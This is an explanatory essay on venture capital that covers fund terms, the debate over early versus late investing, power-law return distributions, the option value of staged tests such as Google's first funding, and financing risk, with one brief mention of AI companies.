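# Early-stage venture investing in new technologies, and how the case for it applies to AI

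## What venture capital is and the argument for early bets

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Many of these companies have little revenue and some have no product yet, so a bank would not lend to them. Investors expect a good part of their holdings to end up worthless, but hope a few will grow large enough to cover the losses and leave a profit.

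Investors disagree about when to buy. Some think the best returns come from small stakes in companies that few people believe in yet, especially those using technology that has only just become possible. They argue that once such a company has clearly succeeded, its share price already reflects that success. Others prefer to wait for evidence that a company will succeed, even if they have to pay more for its shares.

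### How a venture fund works

Most of this money passes through venture funds, which are pools of money that buy stakes in young private companies and usually last about ten years. The people and institutions who supply the money, such as endowments and pension funds, are called limited partners. The adviser who runs the fund generally makes every investment decision, according to *How do private funds provide capital to early-stage companies?*, a staff guide from the SEC, the American securities regulator.

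The standard terms are called "two and twenty". *The Business of Venture Capital* (2020), a slide deck on the investor Fabrice Grinda's website, lists them as a yearly management fee of 2% and a 20% share of the profit, called carried interest. The deck traces the profit share to whaling captains, who kept a percentage of what a voyage earned. Limited partners promise the whole sum at the start, and the manager calls for it in instalments over the first three to five years. A fund usually lasts ten years, with options for two one-year extensions.

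Some funds last longer than ten years. The law firm Cooley mentions funds that wind up after 12 or 15 years, or even later. One likely reason is that companies now take longer to go public. According to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the median company that goes public does so 14 years after its founding, compared with five years two decades ago.

A start-up raises money in rounds, selling new shares in each. The seed round comes first, when investors may have little to judge beyond the founders and a prototype. Series A, Series B and later rounds follow. A fund gets its money out at an exit, when the company lists on a stock market or another company buys it. Sometimes a fund can leave sooner by selling its existing shares to another investor in a secondary sale.

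### One stake, from seed to sale

Suppose limited partners pay $1.25 million into a tiny fund. Fees of 2% a year for ten years take $250,000, and the manager invests the remaining $1 million in a single seed round. The share price in that round values the whole company, including the new money, at $10 million. This is called the post-money valuation, and it means the fund's $1 million buys 10% of the company.

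The company later raises a Series A and a Series B. In each round it issues new shares that make up a fifth of the total after the round, and the fund buys none of them. The fund keeps all its shares, but its stake falls from 10% to 8% and then to 6.4%, which is called dilution. A larger firm then buys the company for $500 million.

| Event | Company's value | Fund's share | Value of stake | Return multiple | TVPI | DPI |
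|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $10m | 10% | $1m | 1x | 0.8 | 0 |
| Series A | $40m | 8% | $3.2m | 3.2x | 2.2 | 0 |
| Series B | $100m | 6.4% | $6.4m | 6.4x | 4.3 | 0 |
| Sale | $500m | 6.4% | $32m | 32x | 20.7 | 20.7 |

The return multiple is the value of the stake divided by the $1 million that bought it. TVPI and DPI measure the limited partners' return, so both divide by the full $1.25 million they paid in. Both figures here exclude the manager's share of profit. TVPI counts cash paid out plus the estimated value of what the fund still holds, while DPI counts only the cash paid out.

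The sale brings the fund $32 million. The limited partners first get back their $1.25 million, and the manager keeps 20% of the remaining $30.75 million. This leaves the limited partners with $25.85 million, or 20.7 times their money. The company's value rose fifty-fold, so dilution, fees and the profit share reduced the multiple by well over half. The limited partners had received nothing before the sale, and the TVPI of 4.3 after the Series B was an estimate based on the price other investors had just paid for new shares.

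### The argument for early bets

Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, a programme that takes small stakes in batches of very young start-ups. By 2012 the companies it had funded were worth around $10 billion, and Dropbox and Airbnb accounted for about three-quarters of that. *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012) concludes that if nearly all the money comes from a handful of enormous successes, investors should care about a start-up's chance of becoming one of them, and its chance of succeeding at all hardly matters. The company with the better odds of a decent result may have the worse odds of a huge one.

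Graham's other premise is that the best ideas look bad at first, because somebody would already have built an obviously good one. When he first heard of Facebook, he thought it was a site for students to waste time on, with a niche market that had no money. He concedes that the great majority of ideas that seem bad are bad, but argues that the rare big winners can make up for the losses. If a big winner returns 10,000 times the stake, an investor who also backs a thousand companies that return nothing still gets back about ten times the total invested.

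A company that looks like a bad idea should also be cheap. Bruce Gibney builds on this point in *What happened to the future?*, the manifesto of Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel co-founded. Gibney looks for unpopular, hard-to-assess companies that face serious but surmountable technical risk and would be extraordinarily valuable if their technology worked. He argues that popular investments tend to disappoint even when the company does well, because the price already reflects investors' high expectations. He adds that ambitious companies may be more likely to succeed than modest ones, since hard problems attract the best engineers and keep imitators out.

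Gibney's evidence is mostly historical. Venture investors backed Intel when semiconductors were new, and Genentech when recombinant DNA was less than five years old. Returns were strong from the 1960s through the 1990s but poor afterwards, which he blames on a turn towards incremental products. Roelof Botha of the venture firm Sequoia told Thiel's students at Stanford in 2012 that the good years of the 1990s may have drawn too much money into the industry, which would also explain the decline. Gibney admits he has "no direct evidence" that backing smart people working on hard technical problems is the right method.

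Thiel wrote in *Zero to One* that the best investment in a successful fund matches or beats all the others put together. Value Investing World's *The biggest secret in venture capital* (2014) quotes the rule he derived from this, which is to back only companies that could return the value of the entire fund. That rule excludes even most companies that become quite successful.

Thiel's example in class was PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion. Masters (2012) recorded in *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183* that the early investors' stake ended up worth about as much as their whole fund, which roughly broke even because the rest of the portfolio did badly. The Series B investors also did well on PayPal, but their fund lost money. The comparison favours investing early, although each fund's result also depended on its size and other holdings.

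Thiel and Graham disagree about how many bets to make. Graham would invest in a very large number of companies. Thiel thinks this amounts to buying lottery tickets, and Investing.com's *Book Review* of *Zero to One* reports that each of his funds concentrates on five to seven companies. Thiel's approach depends much more on judging each company correctly, because Graham's can succeed even if almost all of his bets fail.

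The view still has defenders. Callaghan (2025), in *Consensus Never Built the Future*, complained of "feverish conformity" among seed and late-stage investors, and Slow Ventures' *Closing Thoughts for 2026* repeats that the best outcomes begin in places most investors cannot understand. Leo Polovets of Humba Ventures, which invests at the seed stage or earlier, explained the mechanism most plainly in a 2025 a16z debate, *Is Non-Consensus Investing Overrated?* He said many of his best companies struggled to raise money until they had something to show. Their valuations then rose so fast that later investors could earn only much lower multiples, though still good ones.

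### The case for paying for proof

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took the other side of that debate. He thinks the market for young companies is far more efficient than people suppose, because good companies attract interest early and that raises their price. An investor who is alone in liking a company has probably missed something. Even if the investor is right, the company will need more money within a couple of years, and it can fail if nobody else will invest. Casado advises investors to look for good companies and not be put off by the price. He does not recommend following the crowd, and he expects the start-ups that raised Series B rounds at billion-dollar valuations in 2021 to be one of the biggest wipeouts of capital. Both he and Polovets acknowledged that they had not run the numbers.

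Waiting also avoids many failures. In Masters's notes, Botha says that about half of venture-funded businesses die, and that some later-stage investors aim for three to five times their money with very few losses. How much avoiding failures improves a fund's returns is open to dispute. Chen, in *Why startups are hard*, reported that funds returning two to three times their money and funds returning more than five times lose money on individual investments about equally often. The best funds stand out because their successful investments return more.

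So the case for late investing also needs late winners to be large, and George and Rodriguez (2025) argue in *Modelbusters* that they are. They describe companies that outgrew every forecast. In 2019 most analysts saw the security company CrowdStrike as a replacement for older antivirus software, but it expanded into neighbouring markets and its revenue grew at more than twice the rate analysts had modelled. If forecasters regularly underestimate leaders in this way, a leader's shares can be underpriced even when they look expensive. But George and Rodriguez invest in late rounds for Andreessen Horowitz, and they picked their examples after the companies had succeeded, including two from their own firm's portfolio. The examples show that a leader can be worth more than its price, but not how often this happens.

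In a broader count, George told the podcast 20VC (2025) that 53% of the dollar gains from the top 50 stock-market listings of 2017 to 2025 came at Series C or later. This shows that a great deal of money can earn a profit in late rounds, which matters to anyone with billions to invest. It doesn't show that late investors earned higher returns, because dollar gains also depend on how much was invested. An investor who turns $1 million into $50 million gains $49 million, while one who turns $100 million into $200 million gains more than twice as much but only doubles the original investment.

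Thiel's account of Founders Fund's results complicates the argument for early bets. He told his class that the fund had tested its past portfolios and found one rule that worked "shockingly well", which was to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage whenever a smart investor led a round at a higher price. He thought this worked because most investors do not really believe how uneven outcomes are, so they balk at a steep rise in valuation and set the new price too low. He also thought it was about as hard for a company to grow from $10 million to $100 million as from $1 billion to $10 billion. If he is right on both points, shares in a clearly successful company are sometimes still underpriced, and investing early is less of an advantage than its advocates suggest.

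### What the early-bet argument needs

A little arithmetic shows where the argument can break. Suppose an early investor's companies either succeed on a grand scale or return nothing. Then, before fees,

average return multiple = p × r × V / P

where p is the chance that a company succeeds, V its value at exit, P its post-money valuation when the investor bought in, and r the fraction of the investor's original percentage left after dilution. Take an exit at $5 billion, an entry at $10 million, and dilution that halves the stake. Each success returns 250 times the money, so an average of 3x requires a success rate of 1.2%, or about one company in 83.

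The argument for early bets rests on five claims. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another, but the argument fails if any one of them is weak enough.

1. Outcomes must be very uneven. If successes sold for $500 million instead of $5 billion, each would return 25x, and the investor would need one in about every eight companies to succeed.

2. Early prices must not already reflect the upside. Raise the entry valuation from $10 million to $50 million, leave the rest alone, and the required success rate goes from 1.2% to 6%. This is the claim Casado denies.

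3. Learning must be cheap. A small first stake has option value: the investor can put in more after seeing how the company develops, and is free to stop. That is worth little where the first real evidence costs hundreds of millions. Founders Fund makes this very complaint about drug development, where a company spends too much time and money before it has any real sign that a drug might work. Even at Y Combinator, by Graham's account, it takes about two years to know that a company is a big winner.

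4. The investor must recognise enough of the winners, or at least reach them. Someone who backs a thousand companies can get by with very little foresight, provided the winners are among the thousand. Someone who backs seven needs a great deal. Both need founders to accept their money, and the founders of a sought-after company can choose whose money they take.

5. Fees must not consume the gain. On the terms in the worked example, $80 of every $100 from limited partners reaches companies. An average of 3x on those investments leaves the limited partners with about 2.1x. An average of 1.5x leaves them with less than 1.2x, after a wait of ten years or more.

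## How unevenly venture returns are spread

The case for early bets depends on a few enormous successes, and every large record of venture outcomes contains some. Typically, at least half of investments lose money, while around one in twenty together produce about half or more of what investors get back. The average return depends heavily on how large the biggest successes can be and how often they occur, both of which are much less certain.

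### What the records show

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) covers all the American start-ups in a commercial database whose first early-stage venture money came between 1985 and 2009. For each company, it divides the value at exit by the total that venture investors had put in. For Europe, *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) uses the files of the European Investment Fund, a public-private body that supplies money to venture funds. The files cover 3,592 investments in young companies from 1996 to 2015, of which the funds had exited 2,065.

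Correlation Ventures, a firm that chooses investments with a statistical model, counted more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 (Levine, 2014, *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*). A company that raised four rounds can appear four times, so percentages from this count are not strictly comparable with percentages of companies.

The most quoted figures come from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in many venture funds, but published versions of them conflict. According to the essay *On Power Laws*, 5% of the capital produced half of the returns. Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, say the data begin in 1975. The earliest published account appears to be Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*. Dixon worked at Andreessen Horowitz, which got the data directly from Horsley Bridge. He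 wrote that about 6% of investments, representing 4.5% of the dollars invested, generated about 60% of returns. Evans, writing about the same data for the same firm in *In praise of failure*, put the sample at just over 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014.

| Source | Sample | Lost money | Biggest winners | Winners' share of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | US companies first funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% above 5x | about 50% |
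| Prencipe | 2,065 European exits, 1996–2015 | about 70% | 4% above 5x | almost 50% |
| Levine (Correlation Ventures) | over 21,000 financings, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% at 10x or more | almost 50%, by Levine's estimate |
| Evans (Horsley Bridge) | over 7,000 investments, 1985–2014 | about 50% | 6% at 10x or more | 60% |

Venture investors often describe a good portfolio as one-third failures, one-third money back and one-third successes. The Correlation count is much worse, and the strong markets that followed hardly changed it. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*, reported that in a rerun of the count, almost two-thirds of the previous decade's financings had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned 10x.

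If "returns" in Dixon's figures means gross proceeds, the rest of the investments took 95.5% of the dollars and produced only 40% of the proceeds. As a group, they lost money unless all the investments together returned more than about 2.4x. Returns also varied greatly among the winners. According to Evans, investments that made at least 10x averaged 26.7x in funds that returned three to five times their money, and 64.3x in funds that returned more than five times.

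Two other sources find a milder version of the pattern, though they measure different things. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) compares how much companies raise from one round to the next. Most of the multiples are near or below one, and a few reach about ten. These multiples measure fundraising success, which may differ greatly from what investors earn. For whole funds started in 2017, Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports a median TVPI of 1.89x and a top-decile threshold of 4.08x.

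### Missing exits and missing failures

Outsiders see a company's value only when it goes public, raises money or is acquired. The economist Cochrane pointed out that all three are more likely after the company has done well. A sample built from these values therefore contains too many successes.

Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate*, followed 17,242 American companies, first funded between 1980 and 2006, up to 2018. They had exit values for 97.8% of stock-market listings but only 50.5% of acquisitions, which are usually smaller. Of the 2,954 companies with complete figures, 23.3% had gone public, compared with 11.1% of the full sample. An analyst who used only the complete cases would therefore overestimate the share of companies that go public by a factor of about two.

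They filled the gaps with a statistical model, and their result is sensitive to it. By their main estimate, shareholders as a group, including founders, ended up with 1.42 times as much as if they had put the same money into the stock market at the same times. If the filled-in exit values are a quarter too high, the figure falls to about 1.07. Without the best 5% of companies, shareholders would have done worse than the market.

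Kerr and colleagues also had to make assumptions, valuing acquisitions with no published price at 1.5 times cost and companies that had raised nothing for three years at a quarter of cost. They suspect that most of the unpriced acquisitions were fire sales, so the true share of losses may well exceed 55%. Their overall results held up under a wide range of other assumed values.

Some records over-represent better investors. Levine (2014) also published data on more than 3,000 exited companies from one limited partner, which warned that the data lean towards higher-quality funds. Horsley Bridge's figures cover only funds it chose to back, so they probably lean the same way.

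Counting only completed exits can introduce the opposite error, because a fund may still hold its biggest winner. At the end of the period Prencipe studied, the funds still held 42.5% of their investments. The timing of a sale also matters. One fund sold its stake in Tiscali, an Italian internet company, near the top of the dot-com boom and made more than 100 times its money, while another sold 18 months later and made about 2.5 times.

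### The power law

Investors usually describe this pattern with a power law. Let X be the return multiple of an investment picked at random. Above some minimum x_min,

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^a

The number a is the tail exponent, and a larger a makes big outcomes rarer. If a is 1, doubling a return multiple halves the chance of exceeding it. An investment is then half as likely to return more than 20x as more than 10x, and half as likely to return more than 2,000x as more than 1,000x.

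Sorting the outcomes into bands that double in size (1x to 2x, 2x to 4x, 4x to 8x and so on) shows how this affects the average. Each step up doubles the outcomes and divides their probability by 2^a, so it multiplies the band's contribution to the average by 2^(1−a). When a is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and the mean is infinite because there is no highest band. When a is below 1, each band contributes more than the one beneath it, so the mean is also infinite. The mean is finite only when a is above 1, and then it equals a × x_min / (a − 1).

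Any actual set of investments has a finite average return, but if a is 1 or below, that average tends to keep rising as the set grows, because a larger set is likely to include a larger winner. Neumann (2015) notes in *Power Laws in Venture* that the largest of n outcomes grows roughly as n^(1/a). The best of 100 investments would return around 100 times the minimum if a is 1, but around ten times if a is 2.

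Many venture writers quote the density exponent, a + 1, instead of the tail exponent, a, and usually call it alpha. The density of the distribution, meaning the relative likelihood of outcomes close to x, is proportional to x^−(a+1). The mean becomes infinite at a tail exponent of 1, which is a density exponent of 2. The two exponents are easy to confuse. For example, Prencipe estimates a density exponent but gives it as the slope of a plot whose slope is the tail exponent.

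### An average nobody has observed

Farina and colleagues at the venture firm Moonfire used the Correlation, AngelList and Horsley Bridge figures along with their own data. They settled on a density exponent of 2.05 and a minimum of 0.35, so a is 1.05. The formula fits ordinary outcomes fairly well, giving a 67% chance of losing money and a 3% chance of exceeding 10x, close to the 65% and 4% in the Correlation count.

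The mean is another matter. It comes to 1.05 × 0.35 / 0.05, or about 7.4x, far above the average in any of the broad records. Suppose instead that no investment can return more than M times its cost, and count every larger outcome as exactly M. The average becomes

(a × x_min − x_min^a × M^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

| Highest multiple allowed (M) | Average multiple | Chance that an investment reaches M |
|---|---|---|
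| No limit | 7.4x | n/a |
| 20,000x | 3.3x | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1,000x | 2.6x | 1 in 4,300 |
| 50x | 1.9x | 1 in 180 |

Farina and colleagues put the largest returns of recent years at between 50x and a little over 1,000x. Their most extreme case is the first private investment in Google, at an estimated 20,000x, and capping returns even at that level removes more than half of the theoretical average of 7.4x. When a is 1.05, each doubling in the range of returns adds 97% as much to the average as the doubling below it, so the average builds up very slowly. Reaching nine-tenths of it requires including returns of about 10 billion billion times the stake, which would turn one dollar into far more than all the wealth in the world.

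Farina and colleagues recognise this and use capped versions in their simulations. They also consider their own minimum of 0.35 too high, because most failed investments return nothing. They correct this by rescaling the losses to extend down to zero, which lowers each average in the table by about 0.16.

Small changes in the exponent matter just as much. A power law's mean is 21 times its minimum when a is 1.05, but only 4.3 times when a is 1.3. The 1.3 figure comes from Othman (2020), *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, which examined 1,808 investments made before Series C through AngelList, an online investing platform. Othman fitted the curve only to the profitable investments and found a density exponent of about 2.3, which corresponds to an a of about 1.3.

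### Why a power law might arise

Neumann derives a power law from two simple assumptions. Every company's value grows at the same continuous rate g, so an investment held for T years returns e^(gT). Exits come at random, with the same small chance at every moment and an average wait of i years, which makes the chance of waiting longer than t years e^(−t/i). An investment returns more than x if the wait is longer than ln(x)/g years. Putting that wait into the formula gives

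P(X > x) = x^(−1/(gi))

This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1/(gi). Faster growth or longer holding makes the tail heavier. Neumann assumes growth of 30% a year (g is about 0.26) and an average wait of four years (i = 4), which gives a tail exponent of about 0.96. The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less.

He compares this with 16 published or derived estimates of the density exponent, which range from 1.68 to 2.27. They cover a mix of quantities, including investment returns, fund results, company valuations and revenue growth. He worked out many of them from summary charts, with a likely error of 0.1 to 0.2. With that much error, many of the true values could be above or below 2, so the estimates cannot settle whether the mean is finite.

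Neumann suggests that competition keeps the exponent near 2. When fast-growing companies are plentiful, the tail gets heavier, which attracts more venture money. Investors then back more companies until the advantage disappears. He proposes checking this against periods when the amount invested changed sharply, but does not do so.

The model's weak point is its assumption that all companies grow equally fast, which makes a big winner just a company that took longer to sell. Google doesn't fit this assumption. Kerr and colleagues report that Sequoia's $12.5 million investment in Google in 1999 had returned 320 times its cost by 2005, while six years of growth at 30% a year would have returned less than five times. But Neumann and Prencipe both cite a 2002 paper by Reed and Hughes in which growth varies at random and the upper tail still follows a power law, so the general idea doesn't depend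 on equal growth.

*On Power Laws* explains the uneven spread through funding rounds instead. If a company has a one-in-two chance of reaching each new round and doubles in value each time it does, it has a one-in-eight chance of reaching 8x and a one-in-64 chance of reaching 64x. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1. Other odds give the same result if the rise in value offsets the risk of elimination. The essay's rough figures for the step from seed to Series A fit this well, since about a third of companies make it and their valuations roughly triple. But the model assumes that a company that fails to raise its next round can cash out at its last valuation, and the essay admits that real companies often can't.

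### Power law or lognormal

If a company's value instead goes through many independent percentage changes, some up and some down, it follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. A lognormal also has a long right tail, but that tail thins out faster and faster, so the mean is always finite. Over moderate return multiples, a lognormal can look almost identical to a power law.

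Othman found that a lognormal distribution matched AngelList's profitable investments up to about 10x but predicted too few returns above that. Othman rejected the lognormal because the best investment had made more than 100x, which would be virtually impossible under the fitted distribution. But this conclusion rests on few large returns, since only 1% of the profitable investments, fewer than 20, had reached 22x. The data also include unsold holdings, generally valued at the price of the latest round, and some of those gains may never turn into cash.

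Prencipe ran a more formal test on the European exits. A power law fitted best for returns above 2.35x, with a density exponent of 2.45. This corresponds to a tail exponent *a* of 1.45, well within the range where the mean is finite. The power law fitted clearly better than an exponential curve, but the test could not distinguish it from a lognormal or from a power law that tapers off at the extremes. Only 244 exits were above the 2.35x cutoff, and Prencipe cites a rule of thumb that calls for more than 300.

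Neumann prefers the power law because bell-curve thinking has so often led investors to underestimate extreme events. That is a good reason to expect returns of 100x or more, but not to extend the curve forever, since no company can be worth more than the whole economy. The capped averages are therefore safer to use, whichever curve fits better.

### Skew without profit

Uneven outcomes do not by themselves make investing profitable. The European exits were about as skewed as the American ones, but Prencipe found that their average return, weighted by the amount invested, was only 1.16 times cost after inflation and before fees. The median was 0.12 times. With the fees from the earlier worked example, limited partners would have lost money at an average of 1.16 times. Levine estimated from the similarly skewed Correlation figures that an average portfolio would return 2.06 times its money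 before fees, or roughly 10% a year.

Kerr and colleagues take the skew as a sign that even expert investors cannot tell in advance which company will be the next Google. Investors don't knowingly back failures, so the losses show that they make many mistakes, but they could still have some skill at choosing companies. The scores that partners at one firm gave companies before investing are more direct evidence on whether they do.

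Lottery payouts are also skewed. Suppose a $1 ticket enters its holder in ten rounds of double or nothing. One player in 1,024 ends up with $1,024, everyone else gets nothing, and players get back $1 on average. If the organiser charges $2 for the same ticket, the payouts are just as skewed, but players lose half their money on average.

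## Why small first investments in untested ideas can pay

A venture investor can usually fund a company in stages and stop when the news is bad. In a seed round, the investor gets shares and also learns more about the idea, such as whether the prototype works or whether anyone wants the product. Because the investor can stop, an idea can be worth trying even if committing all the money at the start would lose money on average.

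### What a test is worth

Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. The average payoff is $100, so anyone who commits the full $110 at the start loses $10 on average.

Suppose the investor can first run a test that the project has a 10% chance of passing. If it passes, its chance of success rises to 10%, and if it fails, it has no chance, so the overall chance is still 1%. After a pass, the project is worth 10% of $10,000 minus the $110 cost, or $890. Only one project in ten gets that far, so the test is worth up to $89.

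The test saves the investor from paying for hopeless projects, though it doesn't improve the project itself. Instead of spending $110 every time, the investor spends it one time in ten, or $11 on average, and still gets an average payoff of $100. The $89 left over is the option value. If the test costs $50, the investor makes $39 on average, but if it costs $100, the investor loses $11 on average and should leave the project alone.

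Real tests are less reliable than this one. Customers may love a prototype that later proves too expensive to make, and a company that will eventually succeed may have a bad first year. In the table, the pass rate is still 10% and the overall chance of success is still 1%, but the test is less accurate.

| Chance of success after a pass | Chance of success after a fail | Eventual winners that fail the test | Most the test is worth |
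|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | none | $89 |
| 5% | 0.56% | 50% | $39 |
| 2% | 0.89% | 80% | $9 |
| 1.1% | 0.99% | 89% | $0 |

The $50 test makes $39 on average in the first row but loses $11 in the second, because the investor now abandons half of the ideas that would have succeeded. By the last row, even a free test is useless, because a pass raises the chance of success only to 1.1%, at which the expected payoff just covers the $110.

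A test can also be useless because the project is too good. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, point out that information has no value if it wouldn't change the investor's decision. Suppose the project costs $50 instead of $110, with the test in the second row. The average payoff after a fail is still about $56, so the investor would fund the project whatever the result and has no reason to run the test.

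Cheaper tests also make much larger projects possible. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's version of the example, success is worth $1 billion and the second stage costs $11 million, so the investor can pay up to $8.9 million for the test. If the test costs only $5.5 million, the second stage can cost up to $45 million. Saving $3.4 million on the test lets the investor spend another $34 million on the second stage, because the investor reaches that stage only one time in ten.

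TerraPower, a nuclear start-up that Bill Gates backed, is a real example. A test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, far too much for a first experiment. Supercomputers let engineers simulate the inside of a reactor and learn a good deal about a design before anyone builds it.

### Who keeps the gain

Option value can make a company worth funding even if its investors earn no profit on average. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, assume that investors compete for deals until they break even on average. In their example, a company needs $4 million for a 20% chance of reaching its second round. If it does, it needs another $10 million for a 40% chance of a $100 million exit.

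At the second round, the company is worth $30 million before the new investment and $40 million after it. A 20% chance of $30 million is worth $6 million today, so the first investor's $4 million buys two-thirds of the company. That stake will be worth $20 million, five times what it cost, if the company reaches the second round, and nothing in the other 80% of cases. The investor breaks even on average, and the founders get all the gain.

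The investor's profit therefore depends on the price. At a post-money valuation of $5 million instead of $6 million, the same $4 million buys 80% of the company and earns 20% on average. At $8 million, it buys half and loses 25% on average. Even at that price, a company that reaches the second round has almost quadrupled in value, which looks impressive despite the average loss.

### How Google got its first money

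In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin tried to license their search technology to the big web portals. According to Google's corporate history, one portal's chief executive told them that users didn't really care about search. But Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, watched a quick demonstration and wrote a cheque for $100,000. Page and Brin raised almost $1 million in all, with the rest coming from family, friends and acquaintances.

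The first small investment in Google paid for a test of its search engine. When the company moved into a rented garage in September 1998, its site was answering 10,000 searches a day. By February 1999, it had eight employees and was answering more than 500,000 searches a day. That June, Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins invested $12.5 million each.

It was still a risky investment. Kleiner Perkins' *Google*, a page on the firm's website, describes the company as the eighteenth search engine, with no business model and a 17-page presentation in which only two pages had numbers. socalTECH (2004), citing Google's stock-market filing, reported revenue of just $220,000 for all of 1999. The investment was also the biggest cheque Kleiner Perkins had ever written. The two firms could see that people used the search engine, but they were paying to find out whether it could become a business.

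Sequoia made more than $4 billion, a 320-fold return, when it sold its stake in 2005. The earliest investors probably did far better per dollar. Farina and colleagues estimate a 20,000-fold return on the first private investment, which would be about 60 times Sequoia's.

David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners passed up a chance to meet Google's founders when they were working in the garage of a college friend of his. In an interview with Ryssdal (2006), *The anti-portfolio*, Cowan recalled that when the friend told him two smart people were building a search engine, he thought the world didn't really need another one. When he heard that they were Stanford students, he asked how he could leave the house without going anywhere near the garage. Bessemer now includes Google in its "anti-portfolio", a public list of successful companies it turned down.

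Cowan's doubts were reasonable, since Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search and most start-ups fail. But he only needed to decide whether Google was worth a closer look, not whether it would succeed, and looking would have meant just a short walk.

Google was also unusually easy to finance. It never needed another private round after 1999, and it announced in late 2001 that it was profitable. Most start-ups have to go back to investors several times.

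### Cheaper tests, and many more of them

Kerr and colleagues repeat an industry estimate that the cost of setting up a given internet company fell over a decade from $5 million to less than $50,000. One reason was cloud computing. Founders used to buy enough servers for the customers they would have if the company succeeded, which it probably wouldn't. From 2006 they could rent computing power from Amazon in small amounts and add more as customers arrived.

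Renting servers costs more per unit than owning them, so cloud computing mainly made it cheaper to find out whether a company would work. Dropbox, which started in 2007, kept its users' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own machines to save money.

Ewens and colleagues used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service to study how cheaper tests affect venture investing. They collected data on 8,961 American companies that had raised a first early-stage round between 2002 and 2010. Some were in industries that cloud computing helped, such as software and online retail, and others were in industries it barely affected, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy. The researchers compared how the two groups changed after 2005, since a general boom or slump in venture capital should have affected both.

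In the industries that benefited, first rounds shrank by 15% to 27% relative to those in other industries. Three years after the first round, the total that companies had raised no longer differed between the two groups, which fits the idea that only the first step had become cheaper. The number of companies receiving first-time funding each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the industries that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 in the others.

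Investors also shifted towards an approach the industry calls "spray and pray". They backed younger founders, fewer of whom had started a company before, and abandoned more companies after the first round. Investors who had been active before 2006 became about 21% less likely to take a board seat.

More of these companies failed, which might simply mean that investors were funding worse ones. Ewens and colleagues could check this by looking at how much the survivors' valuations rose between rounds. In their earlier example, suppose the first stage costs $2 million instead of $4 million. Investors can now back a company with only a 10% chance of reaching the second round, and if it gets there its value rises tenfold instead of fivefold. If cheaper tests lead investors to fund companies like this, the survivors' valuations should rise more between rounds than before. If investors are only funding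 worse companies, the increases should stay about the same.

The jumps were 15% to 20% larger, and successful companies also sold for more relative to the money they had raised. The results held up when the researchers left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture investing, and when they left out companies connected with smartphone apps. But they could calculate the jump for only 1,066 companies. Two of the three researchers were advisers to Correlation Ventures, which supplied some of the data, and had invested in it.

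So cheaper tests seem to have led investors to back more long shots. The study doesn't show whether those investors earned more, because it measures valuations and sale prices, while a fund's return also depends on the price it paid, its fees and how many of its companies failed.

### Where the first test is expensive

Complex technologies received a smaller share of venture investments after 2005, but the number of newly funded companies in industries that cloud computing barely touched still rose by about 30%. Ewens and colleagues found no sign that the software boom had taken money away from these industries. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that such a boom could do so when venture money is scarce, because investors will choose the fields with the cheapest and most informative tests, even if society needs other fields more.

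A small first investment is of little use if it can't pay for an informative test. In renewable energy, for example, a new way of making fuel may work in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether it can make a profit until someone builds a large plant. Kerr and colleagues write that venture investors learned this through bad experiences with biofuels and solar power, then moved to energy software and efficiency. AI companies have the same problem if their first convincing test is very expensive.

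Drug development is slow and expensive too, but it attracts much more venture money than clean energy. Kerr and colleagues explain that a biotechnology company can sell a half-finished project. If early experiments raise a drug's chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1% to 5%, for example, a pharmaceutical company can check the results, rely on the patent and buy the project. The first investors then get paid for what they learned, even though the drug will probably fail.

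### When the next investor doesn't appear

A start-up that passes its test still needs an investor for the next stage, and financing risk is the danger that a sound company can't find one. Suppose that in the $110 example, only half of the projects that pass the test get their second payment. The test's maximum value falls from $89 to $44.50, so the $50 test now loses money.

In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) built a model to explain why rational investors might turn down a good company. The company may need several more rounds of funding before anyone buys it. If investors expect money to be scarce next year, they also expect a buyer to offer less, because the company will have no other source of money. That makes the company worth less today, so some investors refuse to fund it, as the others feared. In the model, the best companies get funded anyway and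 the worst never do, while funding for those in between depends on what investors expect of one another.

Having a rich investor doesn't necessarily protect a company from losing its funding. When the next round comes, that investor faces the same choice as everyone else and has the same reasons to stop. In the model, an investor who has made no binding promise removes this risk only by having enough capital to support the company indefinitely. For a company that needs $5 million a year, that means setting aside $50 million at a 10% discount rate.

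Giving the company more money at the start, the obvious solution, makes it harder to end a project after bad news. No contract can list every kind of bad news that should end a project, and founders with money in the bank tend to keep going. In the $110 example, an investor who hands over everything at the start is back to losing $10 on average, plus the cost of the test.

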